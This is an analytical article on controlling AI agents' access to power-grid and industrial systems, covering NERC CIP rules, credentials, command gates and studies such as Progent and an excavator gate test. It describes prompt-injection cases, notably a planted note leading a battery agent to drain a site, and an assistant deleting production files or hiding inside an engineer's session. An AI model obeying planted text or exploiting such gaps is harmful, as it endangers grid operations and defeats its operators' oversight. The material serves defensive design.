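Both versions require access "by a person". The drafters were working on a different problem, which NERC's *Comments Received* (2023) describes as connections that start on a routable network and then pass through a converter to a serial line. The old wording left it unclear how the definition applied to an old serial-only controller. NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2022) clarifies that such a controller can have interactive remote access even though it has no electronic perimeter.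 The project began in 2016 and produced its final draft in April 2024, so the surviving phrase is not evidence of a decision about AI agents.

FERC (2026) approved the revised definition in March 2026, together with new versions of 11 CIP standards. The rules become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Owners may adopt them sooner if they notify their regional compliance body, but most will work under the older definition until the 2028 deadline.

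### Does an agent's session count?

Classifying a connection as Interactive Remote Access triggers three duties, which Ferris (2025) lists in *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3*: an intermediate system, encryption that ends at that system, and multi-factor authentication. Ferris manages compliance monitoring at Texas RE, the regional body for the Texas grid. The duties protect systems in the medium and high impact tiers, which NERC assigns by potential harm, so this example assumes that one of the battery sites is in one of those tiers.

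The battery agent connects every five minutes on a timer, and no person starts the connections. On a plain reading, its access is not "by a person" and the three duties do not apply. If it were enough that a person set the agent running, perhaps months ago, the exclusion for system-to-system communication would exclude almost nothing, because people also set up every scheduled script and every server that polls for readings.

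A shorter task is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer types "find out why site 7 keeps alarming and fix it", and the agent connects under its own account a few seconds later. Under the older definition, she is arguably a person employing a "remote access technology", namely the agent. The revised definition drops those words, but she could still be described as a person using a routable protocol through an intermediary. That description is harder to defend if the agent is still working six hours later, after she has gone home. Neither definition specifies when a person's access becomes a program's.

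Some controls still apply to an agent outside the definition. Texas RE's *CIP-005-7* (2022) says owners must be able to identify and disable a vendor's active sessions, whether the access is interactive or system-to-system. The new CIP-005-8 also requires owners to let only needed routable communications through the perimeter, regardless of the sender. The agent therefore still needs a firewall rule, but CIP does not require the owner to route it through a jump host or ask for a second factor. CISA and its partners advise sending AI traffic through the existing jump host, but their guidance is voluntary.

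Extending the definition to agents would not be enough on its own, because multi-factor authentication is designed for people. The factors are typically something a person knows, something they have and something they are, such as a password, a phone and a fingerprint. An agent has only data, and if its owner gives it two secrets and stores both on the same server, an attacker who takes over the server gets both. A better equivalent would combine a key locked in a hardware module with an independent check on the program asking to use it.

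NERC could address this in work already under way. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a proposed "100 series" of standards alongside the existing ones. Owners would choose one series or the other for each asset. The proposal responds to cloud services and future technologies, since the current standards assume that the regulated company owns and controls the hardware. The new standards would be a natural place to define an agent.

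*CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a July presentation by a NERC manager, suggests that agents are not yet a priority. In a survey with 88 responses, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 emerging risks. The recommended changes to the standards include no rule on AI agents' access, but they do include multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access to low-impact systems. FERC (2026) has already approved authentication of remote users for these systems. If the new requirement relies on the existing definition of interactive remote access, it will have the same gap for agents.

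### Vetting an agent like an employee

CIP-004, the personnel standard, governs which people may have access. NERC's *CIP-004-8* (2024), the final draft of the newly approved version, requires people to complete training before they get electronic access to the systems covered. The training covers nine topics, including incident response and the risks of connecting systems, and they must repeat it at least every 15 calendar months. Employers must confirm each person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, covering the person's current residence and anywhere else they lived for six months or more in that time. Employers must renew these checks every seven years and verify that contractors' staff have had equivalent ones. The standard also sets deadlines for removing access.

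Little of this carries over to an agent. Confirming its identity makes sense, and software has good ways to do it. But a newly released model has no seven-year history or past residences to check. It could pass any quiz on the training slides, but answering questions about incident response doesn't show how it would act in an incident. A criminal record check also works partly because people have continuous lives and something to lose, so past conduct is some guide to future conduct, but a model update breaks that continuity.

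CIP-004 is written for "individuals", so it could be read either as exempting an agent from vetting or as denying it access because only vetted individuals may have it. The second reading would also bar ordinary programs, which routinely exchange data with BES Cyber Systems without criminal record checks. The first is closer to current practice with software, but it leaves out the people who can rewrite the agent's instructions or change its tools. Such a person could alter how a battery runs without logging in to it. The purpose of CIP-004 seems to call for vetting these people, even if the agent's account is not a person's account.

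### Alrich's case against

In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, February 2026), Tom Alrich, who has blogged about grid security since 2013, argues that the CIP standards should never accept AI agents as vetted staff. He was responding to several well-known people in the field who were debating how, and no longer whether, to expand the standards to allow AI.

1. People can accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before using it, and if they trust the supplier to fix serious faults or admit that it can't.
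2. No one can assess an LLM in this way. An expert system consists of if-then rules that an engineer can read, but what an LLM has learned is too complex for anyone to understand, so no one can audit it.
3. The grid needs 100% certainty. If an agent can de-energise a line in an emergency, no one can be certain that it will never do so because of an emergency it has made up.
4. Nor can the supplier trace a fault in an LLM to its cause. It can add an improvised control, but the fault may return in a slightly different form.
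5. An agent should therefore never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, and CIP-004 should never treat an agent as a human who has passed the background check and the training.

Alrich would still allow an LLM to advise an authorised person who then acts, because the LLM would not affect the grid within 15 minutes. That is the time limit in NERC's definition of a BES Cyber Asset.

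The demand for complete certainty is the weakest premise. Relays sometimes trip when they shouldn't, and operators make mistakes. No one can inspect an operator's thinking either, and CIP-004 exists because employers have to rely on indirect evidence about people. If uncertainty disqualified agents, it would disqualify staff too. Alrich's list of AI harms adds little support, since he got most of it by asking Google's AI. It includes a fatal self-driving car crash and a racist chatbot, but no case from a control room.

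A weaker premise can still support Alrich's conclusion. An owner needs to know that bad commands are rare enough. For an agent, showing this takes hundreds of thousands of trials, and the results do not carry over to the next update or cover deliberate manipulation. One agent can also make the same mistake at 20 sites, whereas a human operator's errors are mostly her own. This is a good reason to keep agents away from some commands for now, though more evidence or better limits could change that, a possibility Alrich's version of the argument rules out.

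The fourth premise leaves out controls outside the model. A fixed command gate that rejects any setpoint above 80 MW will do so whatever caused the agent's mistake. But his own example, the de-energised line, is hard for a gate to handle. Opening a breaker is a yes-or-no action with no safe range, so the gate would have to confirm the emergency from independent measurements, which is much of a protective relay's job.

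Alrich also conflates whether an agent is a vetted human with whether it should have access. Someone can agree that an agent is not a vetted human and still give it access under a separate category, with a narrow set of commands and duties written for software. He objects to "full electronic access", and it is hard to see why any agent would need that. In an earlier post, *AI and critical infrastructure*, he joked that he might change his mind once AI became as intelligent as a nematode worm. His 2026 argument is better because it does not depend on how intelligent the models are.

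He does not name the people on the other side. The closest to a named proponent is PhronEdge, a vendor of compliance software. A June 2026 entry in its *Regulatory intelligence, explained* (2026) claims that every CIP standard assumes a human operates the grid, and offers to map nine of the standards to equivalents for AI agents. That claim is too strong, because the definition of Interactive Remote Access itself mentions communication between systems. Much of the material on agent identity comes from companies like PhronEdge that would profit from new access controls.

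Commercial interests aside, there is a decent case for extending the standards to cover agents. If the standards have no category for agents, an owner can set one up as an ordinary service account, with no second factor, no jump host and no review of who writes its instructions. A new category could require all three. Alrich fears an extension that gives agents a person's privileges, but an extension could equally subject them to tighter restrictions than they face now.

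### How software proves its identity

The simplest credential for software is a secret, such as a password or an API key, that the program sends with each request. Security engineers call this a bearer credential because it works for anyone who has it, including someone who finds it in a log file.

Certificates let a program log in without sending a secret. The program holds a private key, and an authority that the plant trusts signs a certificate linking the matching public key to a name, such as "battery-agent". In mutual TLS, a common way to secure connections, each side presents its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the current connection. The other side checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. An eavesdropper learns nothing it could use to log in later, but a thief who copies the private key can still impersonate the program.

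Short-lived workload credentials reduce the value of such a theft because a stolen copy may be useless within a day. SPIFFE is a prominent open standard for identifying running programs with such credentials. When a program starts, a component on the same machine checks facts about it, such as the account it runs under and the software image it came from. If these match what the owner registered, the program receives a credential, which the system automatically replaces before it expires.

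Unlike these credentials, delegated tokens show whom the agent is working for. They can name both the agent and its human principal, the person whose authority it is using. Suppose the engineer authorises the agent to run site 7 for the afternoon. At 14:05 the agent proves its own identity to a token service and asks to act for her. The service returns a token that names her as the subject and the agent as the actor, is valid only at site 7's gateway, permits only changes to the output setpoint, and expires at 14:10. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and scope, and whether the agent presenting it holds the right key. The command gate then checks the requested setpoint value.

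| Credential | What a valid one shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | The sender has the secret | Whether the sender is the rightful holder |
| Certificate with mutual TLS | The sender has the private key for this name | Which program is using the key |
| Short-lived workload credential | A registered program recently ran in the expected place | Which model, instructions and tools it was using |
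| Delegated token | This agent may act for this person, within this scope, until this time | Whether the person wanted this particular command |

The third row is a particular problem for LLM agents. The program on the service company's server may be a few thousand lines of code that send text to a model on the supplier's computers. A workload check examines that code, so it would still pass if the supplier had replaced the model overnight. It also doesn't cover the agent's saved notes or the repair order the agent has just read.

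An owner can close part of this gap by keeping a signed record of the approved model version, instructions and tool list, and having the token service refuse any agent that does not match it. This check would catch an edited instruction file, but it would catch a new model only if the supplier reported its versions accurately. It could do little about text the agent reads while working.

Naming a human principal is also less informative for an agent that runs around the clock. At 3 a.m., the battery agent's token might name a manager who signed a form in the spring. She is formally accountable but knows nothing about the 5,760 setpoints the agent sends in her name each day. The owner could instead have the grant expire at the end of every shift, so that the incoming operator has to renew it. Each of the three daily renewals would then name someone who is on duty and can see the screen.

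### Treating the model as untrusted

Each credential covers only part of the problem. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to show this. Dantuluri and Sundi both work at VotalAI, which sells an access-control product for AI agents. Under the paper's strict and sensible standard, a system is well governed only if an agent cannot exceed the authority someone delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls the agent's output. Meeting the standard therefore depends on what the rest of the system allows, regardless of how trustworthy the model is.

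They derive eight requirements from this standard. Every action should be traceable to a human grant, and each handover to another agent should be able to narrow the authority but never widen it. Each credential should be tied to one program and expire quickly, and the underlying keys should change automatically. Revocation should quickly reach every point where the system checks access. The system should keep a tamper-evident record and, most importantly, something other than the model should make access decisions.

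According to Dantuluri and Sundi, no single existing standard satisfies all eight. Mutual TLS satisfies only one, by tying a credential to its holder. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard way to issue delegated tokens, traces an action back to a human grant, but on its own it does not stop a thief from using a stolen token. The standards have to be combined, and there is not yet a standard way to do that for agents that delegate to other agents.

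They also looked at four common tools for building agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, while MCP partly met several. The first three are not access-control products, so the finding is mainly a warning against deploying them with their defaults unchanged. Dantuluri and Sundi cite separate work that reached a similar conclusion for an overlapping set of frameworks.

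Their remedy is a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools and checks every call. It blocked all four types of attack they tried and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. They also simulated 2,000 scenarios in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent (an agent to which another has handed part of its task). The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment with a shared bearer credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

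That last comparison confirms that the broker works as designed, but it does not measure how much access agents have in real companies. Dantuluri and Sundi gave the baseline agent a credential for everything and the other agent a token for only its own task, so the difference in what the agents could reach followed from the setup. They have not released their code, so outsiders can't rerun the tests on it.

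One of the four attacks, the confused deputy, poses a similar difficulty. In this attack, an attacker tricks an agent into misusing authority it legitimately has. The broker blocks the misuse if it falls outside the narrowed grant. But if the battery agent is allowed to write setpoints at site 7, and an attacker plants a sentence in a maintenance note that leads it to empty that site's battery at noon, every token check succeeds.

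Speed, at least, is not an obstacle. In their tests, issuing a token took 5.4 microseconds and checking one took 2.6, so doing both for all 5,760 of the battery agent's daily setpoints would take about a twentieth of a second a day. The tests ran on one laptop, and a real token service would add network delays, but the five minutes between rounds leave plenty of time for them.

Many field devices in a plant also cannot authenticate anyone, a limit that office applications may not have, so identity checks usually end at the gateway or the SCADA server. Beyond that point, the controller receives an ordinary command from its usual master. In the Booz Allen test, a single gateway had live connections to 14 devices, so a lot can depend on that last check.

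### An agent inside the engineer's session

Instead of having its own account, an agent may use a person's, as when an engineer runs an AI assistant on the laptop she uses to reach the plant. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a trade-press opinion piece, points out that such a tool works within the logged-in user's permissions, so a plant that has never approved an AI agent may have one anyway. In one of its two invented examples, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up his laptop, and it deletes old files that turn out to be production records on a shared plant drive. In the other, a technician loses her remote connection after an update, asks an assistant for help and removes a security fix on its advice. Only the first example shows an agent using inherited access, because in the second the technician made the change herself.

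Under the CIP definition, an agent hidden in an engineer's session appears fully compliant. The engineer is a person, and she initiated the access. She passed multi-factor authentication and went through the intermediate system, so the session satisfies all three duties, and the records show only her. If the owner instead openly gives the agent its own account, the owner may have none of those duties for the agent's access.

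Multi-factor authentication shows that the engineer was present when the session began, but not who chose a command 40 minutes later. A jump host may also be unable to distinguish the engineer from an AI assistant, because an assistant that controls the laptop's keyboard and mouse sends the same signals as a person using them. Very fast or regular typing might reveal the assistant, but software can also type more slowly.

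Banning AI assistants on these laptops is an obvious first step. But a written ban is a procedural control, and *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019), from ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies, warns owners not to rely on procedural controls alone for remote access. The owner can back up the ban by allowing only approved programs to run on any laptop that connects to the plant. It can also require a physical action that software on the laptop can't perform, such as touching a hardware key, before each command that changes how the equipment runs. A tired engineer might still touch the key without reading the command, especially if the assistant sends her 30 requests an hour.

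If engineers find assistants useful, a ban may only encourage them to hide the tools. The owner could instead give the assistant its own identity and a delegated token that names the engineer as its principal. The assistant could then have less access than the engineer, perhaps only permission to read alarms at one site, and the logs could record both identities. This only works if using the approved assistant is about as convenient as using a hidden one.

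### Zero trust in a plant

A login check at the start of a session is poorly suited to an agent whose behaviour may change partway through. Under zero trust, defenders assume an attacker may already be inside the network, so they keep verifying users, devices and communications. In early October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a paper on applying zero trust to OT. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper is mainly for owners of national security systems, military networks and defence contractors' networks. It warns that adding AI to OT brings new risks and that attackers are using AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster. ExecutiveGov also reports that in April CISA, with the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State, published zero-trust guidance for OT that includes identity and access controls among its priorities.

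The revised grid rules leave room for this approach. The older CIP-005 required owners to control traffic at a defined access point on the perimeter. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) explains that the new version sets an objective, to permit only needed communications, and lets owners choose how to meet it. They may enforce it with checks at or near each system, down to individual processes. For the battery fleet, the gateway at site 7 could check the agent's token with every setpoint, and a successful login at site 6 would give the agent no access to site 7. However, the definition of Interactive Remote Access still depends on whether a person is involved.

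Verifying every request limits what a thief can do with a stolen session and lets the owner cut off an agent between commands. It does not improve the commands themselves, so an agent that has misread the price forecast can pass 5,760 identity checks a day and send a poor setpoint after each one.

It also makes the plant depend on the identity system. If the token service fails at 17:55, the gateway can refuse the agent's next command or accept it unverified. Refusing is the usual choice in office security, but at a battery it leaves the last setpoint in force, perhaps 80 MW of discharge, until the cells are empty or something else intervenes. The site controller therefore needs its own rule for missing commands, such as holding the setpoint for ten minutes and then ramping down to zero. An operator also needs a way to access the system without the failed service.

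## Privileged access: deciding which commands an agent may send

An agent that has proved its identity still needs permission for each command it sends. The owner therefore has to decide in advance which commands may take effect, and with what values.

### Why "operator" is too broad a role

Least privilege means that each party has only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, applies this principle to connections between machines as well as to people.

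Control systems usually grant permissions by role. At the battery company, the "operator" role might let someone change setpoints, start and stop inverters, acknowledge alarms and open breakers at all 20 sites, day or night. If each site has 40 such controls, the role covers 800. The agent needs only 20 of them, one output setpoint per site, but with this role it could use all 800 and enter any value the screen accepts.

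Companies tolerate broad roles because trained operators leave most of their controls alone and wouldn't open a breaker out of curiosity. Companies can't count on the same restraint from an agent, so they should plan as if it might use any control its role allows.

An agent's permission needs are also harder to work out than an ordinary program's. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that the user sets a goal while the agent chooses the operations, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. To cool a hot rack, for example, the battery agent could lower the site's output, speed up a coolant pump or open a breaker. An owner who permits all three restores most of the access that came with the operator role. It is better for the owner to choose the route first, in this case by permitting only changes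 to output setpoints, and let the agent plan within it.

### The parts of a permission

A useful permission for an industrial agent has six parts. This example would suit the battery agent at site 7. Negative numbers mean charging.

| Part | Battery agent's permission at site 7 |
|---|---|
| Device | The site controller's output setpoint |
| Command type | Write a new value; no start, stop, breaker or configuration commands |
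| Value range | −80 MW to 80 MW |
| Rate of change | At most 8 MW in any five minutes |
| Plant condition | No maintenance under way; no increase in charging or discharging during a temperature alarm; charge above 60% until 16:00 |
| Time window | Until the end of the shift |

All six have to hold at once. If *u* is the requested setpoint, *u*₀ the last accepted one, *s* the measured state of the plant and *t* the time, a setpoint command to site 7 passes only if

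−80 ≤ *u* ≤ 80, |*u* − *u*₀| ≤ 8, *s* ∈ *S* and *t* ∈ *T*

where *S* is the set of plant states in which the command is allowed and *T* is the permitted period. (This assumes one command per five-minute round.)

Checking the value range requires only the command itself. Checking the rate of change also requires a record of earlier commands. Checking the plant condition requires live measurements, so it is the most expensive check to build, but it is also the one that can prevent slow harm. For example, the 60% floor would stop an agent from emptying the battery by noon through a series of individually permitted commands, but an engineer has to anticipate that problem and set the floor beforehand.

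Refusing a command can be unsafe. During a temperature alarm, the rule blocks only increases, because blocking every change would prevent the agent from reducing the output of a hot rack. Under the 8 MW limit, the agent would still need 50 minutes to bring the site from 80 MW to zero. Emergency unloading should therefore stay with the battery management system, which can disconnect a rack without waiting for the agent.

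### How a command gate works

The command gate turns the permission into a check on every request. For the battery agent, it could work like this:

1. The gate checks the agent's token to confirm who is asking.
2. It reads the request into a fixed form, such as site, command and megawatts, and refuses anything that doesn't fit.
3. It looks up the device and command type on a list of permitted pairs and refuses anything missing from the list.
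4. It compares the value with the permitted range and with the last setpoint it accepted.
5. It checks the plant's condition using measurements that do not pass through the agent.
6. It confirms that the permission is still in force and that the request is recent.
7. It records the new setpoint and sends it to the SCADA server.
8. It logs the decision and returns a reason for any refusal.

Engineers call the fixed form in step 2 a schema. NCSC recommends checking the structure and values of messages at boundaries such as the one in front of SCADA software or a PLC, and accepting only traffic that matches a known good pattern. It also recommends decoding any encoded content inside a message, because a field can have the right length and format and still contain a bad value.

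Steps 4 to 7 have to run without interruption. Suppose site 7 is at 40 MW and two requests arrive together, one for 48 MW and one for 32 MW. Each is within 8 MW of the current setpoint. If the gate checked both before recording either, it would pass both, and the output would jump by 16 MW.

The gate has to sit outside the model, where text that the agent reads can't override it. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two language models that proposed targets and speeds for an excavator. Each model received 30 clean prompts, each paired with one containing an attack. Without a gate, 29 or 30 of the 30 attacks in each test led to an unauthorised command, even when the model's instructions stressed safety. With a gate outside the model that checked commands against mission limits and physics, none did, and all 30 clean commands still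 went through. Both models were tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones would probably resist more of the attacks.

The command gate also has to be separate from the agent at the machine and network level. It should run on a computer the agent can't log in to, under rules the agent can't edit, and it should be the only route to the equipment, a property security engineers call complete mediation. An agent with direct access to a SCADA gateway like the one in the Booz Allen test could bypass the gate.

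### AC4A and Progent

Most software for controlling which commands an agent may send was designed for office work. Zhou and Zhang sort the research into four groups: writing policies, establishing identity and delegation, enforcing limits on actions and resources, and controlling how information flows. They place AC4A and Progent in the enforcement group. Both intercept the agent's calls, but they differ in what a permission can specify.

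Sharma and Grossman (2026) argue in *AC4A* that an agent today has either full access to an application or none. To add one calendar event, for example, it needs access to the whole calendar. In AC4A, a permission pairs a resource with an action, and resources form a tree, so a user can grant "read" on October 2026 and nothing else. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A refuses the call unless the user's grants cover all of them.

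The same tree could run from fleet to site to setpoint, which would cover the device and the command type. A value range or a rate of change fits less naturally, because an action in AC4A is just a name, such as "write".

Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient" and acknowledge that AC4A relies on information it doesn't verify. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it reads to mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. A similar error at a plant would be a tag list in which the label for site 7 writes to site 17. AC4A also leaves any part of a web page that no rule mentions visible to the agent. That is reasonable for a logo, but on a browser-based operator screen it could leave the agent able to press an unlisted button. A command gate should therefore block any command its rules don't mention.

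The paper demonstrates AC4A on tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These examples show how the mechanism works but don't measure how often it stops an attack.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do measure this. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, so it can include a value range, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Because an office agent's tasks vary, an LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional logic program, called an SMT solver, then compares the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

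*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

that is, when it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who fools the LLM can therefore get it to ask for more access, but can't widen the policy without approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of prompt-injection attacks in two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office files, the rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. The approver in these tests accepted every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

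Attacks succeeded less often against an agent running on a better model, Claude Sonnet 4, but 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks still worked when it had no defence. Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the failure rate to zero. That is encouraging for the battery agent, because its job is the same every day and engineers can write its rules once, without an LLM. Progent supports this with fixed policies that take priority over anything the LLM writes.

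*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of Progent. Progent checks the agent's tool calls but not its text output, so it would not stop the battery agent from giving an operator bad advice. Its guarantees are only as good as its policies, and people make mistakes when writing them. Hostile tool results could also cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver check addresses this last weakness, as long as whoever receives the request sometimes refuses it.

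Neither system has a published test on industrial equipment. The 1.0% success rate for attacks on an office assistant can't be used to estimate how often an agent controlling a battery would send a bad setpoint.

### A one-use permit for an excavator

With physical machines, conditions can change between approval and action, which is rarely a problem with calendars. The excavator study's design addresses this. An operator issues a contract listing the permitted dumping areas, movements and numerical limits. The LLM proposes an action, and a conventional program turns it into an exact motion. If the motion passes the checks, the gate issues a one-use lease, which is a signed permit tied to that motion, that contract, the machine's current position and an expiry time. Just before the machine moves, the gate checks everything again and allows only a small drift in position. During the motion,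 a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission still holds.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues compared 14 versions of the gate on 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. The full version let through no unauthorised motion and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. The weaker versions show what each check contributes:

| Gate | Unauthorised motions released, of 552 attacks |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
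| Physical feasibility only | 504 |
| Mission limits only | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the permit's validity at release | 120 |
| Everything at approval and again at release | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not have produced an unauthorised motion under any gate. Checking physics alone did not help here, because a smooth motion can still dump soil in the wrong place. The 120 failures in the fourth row came from changes after approval, such as a withdrawn permission or a different motion presented under the same permit. Another version required an exact match with the machine's approved position. It blocked every attack but also refused 24 legitimate requests because of a 4-millimetre drift.

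For the battery, the equivalent would be a permit for a single increase from 40 to 80 MW at site 7, valid until 17:05 and only while the charge is within two percentage points of its level at approval. The margin is needed because the charge is always changing, so a permit that required an exact match would be useless.

The study also restricts which sources may fill in each part of a command. The destination, the type of movement and the units must come from a trusted command, while sensor observations may supply only certain approved numbers. This applies a distinction Zhou and Zhang draw between information that may inform a decision and information that may authorise one. Under such a rule, the battery agent could take the price of power from a price feed, but it could not add a site to its list because of a sentence in a repair note.

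The gate had no failures in 504 meaningful attacks, but the researchers designed the attack types themselves. The attacks were therefore not a random sample, so the rule of three can't be used to put the failure rate below about 0.6%. The researchers' proof that the gate releases only motions matching a current approval is better evidence. The proof assumes that the clock, position sensors and signing keys are sound. It also assumes that no command can reach the machine by another route, which is often untrue in plants with old controllers.

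A command can still have effects after the permission for it ends. When the operator closed a dumping area while the bucket was emptying, up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil still fell there, compared with 1.23 when nothing monitored the motion. All the machine tests ran in simulation, which paused while the software calculated how to stop. That calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds, during which a real excavator would have kept moving.

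### Bounds set by operators: Google's cooling system

The best-known real example of such limits predates LLM agents. In August 2018, Google gave an AI system control of the cooling in several data centres. Until then, the system had made recommendations and managers had decided whether to follow them (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle closely resembling the battery agent's. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the most efficient one that satisfied safety constraints written by the operators. The local control system checked that action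 against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its ordinary rules.

The duplicate check at the site protects against model errors, and it could also catch bad commands caused by a bug in the cloud software or by someone altering a command on its way to the site. The battery company could copy this by putting one gate at its own office and another at each site.

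Google also kept the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings in return for safety and reliability, and Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They report average savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch. The earlier advisory system had saved about 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review. All of these figures come from Google, and the 30% and 40% may rest on different baselines.

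This is good evidence that operators can limit a learning system's actions and still benefit from it, but it is weaker evidence about LLM agents. The cooling system chose from a defined set of actions and, as Gamble and Gao describe it, worked from sensor data, so an instruction planted in a work order could not have redirected it.

### The network path

A command gate works only if traffic has to pass through it, so controlling what an agent may send includes controlling its network path. On 15 January, ASD's ACSC (2026) announced the UK-led connectivity principles, for which it was the Australian partner. The principles describe goals, not minimum requirements, and cover OT connections in general, with no separate rules for AI agents.

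NCSC recommends that every connection start inside the plant and go outward, so that the plant doesn't have to leave a port open for outsiders to find. An outside party that needs access should connect to a broker in the DMZ, which relays the traffic. For data, NCSC suggests keeping a copy of the plant's historian in the DMZ and feeding it through a one-way link.

The battery agent has to send commands, so a copy of the data isn't enough, but it can send them without an inbound connection. It leaves its 20 setpoints with a broker, and every five minutes the gateway at each site connects outward and collects its own. This removes the open port, so an attacker scanning the internet would find nothing at the site to attack. Commands can still reach the inverters, because the rule about outbound connections only restricts which side opens the connection, and commands can come back over it unless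 the link is truly one-way.

A site that fetches setpoints from a broker technically follows CISA's advice against standing inbound access, but the agent still has ongoing influence over the equipment.

NCSC also recommends just-in-time access, in which a connection is open only when someone needs it. If each site connects for ten seconds in every five minutes, the link is open for about 3% of the day. This gives an intruder less time to exploit the link, but it doesn't limit the agent, because the agent is connected whenever the link is open.

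For commands, it is more useful to follow NCSC's advice to write a business case for each connection, with a named senior risk owner and agreed risk thresholds. For the fleet, a gate can enforce a threshold such as the largest change in output the company is prepared to cause in 15 minutes.

### Does IEC 62443 already solve the problem?

Many industrial firms follow ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for automation and control systems. Under it, owners group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define the paths between them, called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says that firms following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that only explicitly permitted traffic can cross a zone boundary, so an AI feature can't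 communicate outside its zone without permission.

One common worry is that a SCADA package will arrive with an AI assistant that tries to send plant data to its vendor's cloud. If the owner has defined no conduit for that traffic, the firewall will block it, even if nobody knows the assistant is there.

The argument is much weaker for an AI that acts. An assistant built into the SCADA server can change a setpoint in its own zone without crossing any boundary. The battery agent does cross a boundary, but through a conduit the owner opened because the agent needs it to do its job. That conduit will carry a harmful command to discharge everything at noon as readily as a useful one to charge overnight.

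Reynolds was talking about embedded AI, however, and the series includes requirements on what authenticated users may do, as well as on zones and conduits. A firm that applied these strictly to an agent might end up with something close to the six-part permission above. But its engineers would still have to choose the 8 MW and 60% figures, and the protection would depend on how well they chose. Following the standard reduces the risk of unwanted connections, but it is little evidence that an agent won't send unwanted commands over a permitted one.

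Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells remote-access software for industrial sites, is more cautious in the same article. He wants firms to deny AI tools direct access to production equipment and require human approval for any change AI recommends in critical infrastructure.

### Limits for one site and for the fleet

Owners tend to set limits one machine at a time, which works badly when a single agent controls many machines. The 8 MW limit at site 7 is only a tenth of the site's rating, but if all 20 sites have the same limit, the agent can move 20 × 8 = 160 MW in one five-minute round. In three rounds, or 15 minutes, it can move 480 MW, as much as six sites at full output. No site's gate would refuse any of these commands, because each checks only the change at its own site.

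The remedy is a limit on the total. If *Δᵢ* is the change at site *i* in one round, the gates enforce

|*Δᵢ*| ≤ 8 MW for each site, and |*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δ*₂₀| ≤ 50 MW for the fleet

| Limits in force | Largest fleet change in 5 minutes | In 15 minutes | Time from zero to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MW per site | 160 MW | 480 MW | 50 minutes |
| 8 MW per site and 50 MW for the fleet | 50 MW | 150 MW | 2 hours 40 minutes |

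The fleet limit cuts the worst 15-minute change by more than two-thirds, but the fleet then takes 2 hours 40 minutes to reach full output (last column), so it will miss part of an evening peak. To avoid this, the company could start ramping earlier, or a person could approve a faster ramp for a particular hour.

Opposite changes also cancel out in the formula's sum. If ten sites go up by 8 MW and ten go down by 8 MW, the total is zero, and the grid's overall balance doesn't change. But if the sites that go up by 8 MW are all in one valley, the local lines may overload. The company would then need a separate limit for each area.

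If the limit resets every five minutes, the agent could make 50 MW of changes just before a reset and another 50 MW just after it, for a total of 100 MW within seconds. The gate should instead count all changes over the previous five minutes.

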